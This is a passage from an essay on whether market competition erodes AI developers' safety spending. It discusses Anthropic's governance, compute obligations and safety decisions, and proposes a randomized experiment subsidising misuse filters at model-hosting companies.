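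Anthropic's owners also have unusual freedom to spend money on safety. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says it is legally required to balance shareholders' financial interests against its public mission. An independent trust can elect most of the directors, and the founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, so ordinary shareholders couldn't outvote them to cut the safety budget.

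This protection has limits. Anthropic has agreed to spend about $450 billion on computing over the next seven to ten years, and can't cancel most of it. That is $45 billion to $64 billion a year, so without new revenue its June reserves would cover only two to three years. Most of its income depends on how much customers use its models each month, so it could come under pressure quickly if they left for a better rival.

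Anthropic's decision in February to weaken a promise for fear of falling behind is more worrying because the company could easily afford to keep its existing safeguards. But its wealth also helped it hold back Mythos and delay pretraining, which a company close to bankruptcy might not have done. Anthropic's record therefore gives little idea of how a poorer company would behave, and there are only a few other leading developers to compare it with.

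A stronger test would follow many companies with thin profits, including those that fail. Companies that host the same openly available model would suit this test because their customers can switch between them without losing quality. Suppose 40 of them run a misuse filter that costs 5 percent of revenue, and researchers pay the full cost for 20 of them, chosen at random. Outside inspectors would test the filters every few months, since a company could quietly weaken its filter while still claiming to run it.

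If 18 of the 20 subsidised companies still ran an effective filter after two years, compared with 6 of the 20 unsubsidised ones, competition would have reduced safety among companies that had to fund it themselves. If most of the 14 unsubsidised companies that lost the filter had switched it off and stayed in business, their owners would have become less willing to pay for it. If most had closed, competition would have driven out the companies that kept paying.

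Researchers couldn't run such an experiment on OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but they could study what happens when a leading developer loses access to funding or a rival drops an expensive safeguard. They would need records of each company's safety spending from before the change, and a comparison with developers it didn't affect. Companies could make this easier by publishing in advance the planned date of each training run and release, and the conditions for ending any delay.
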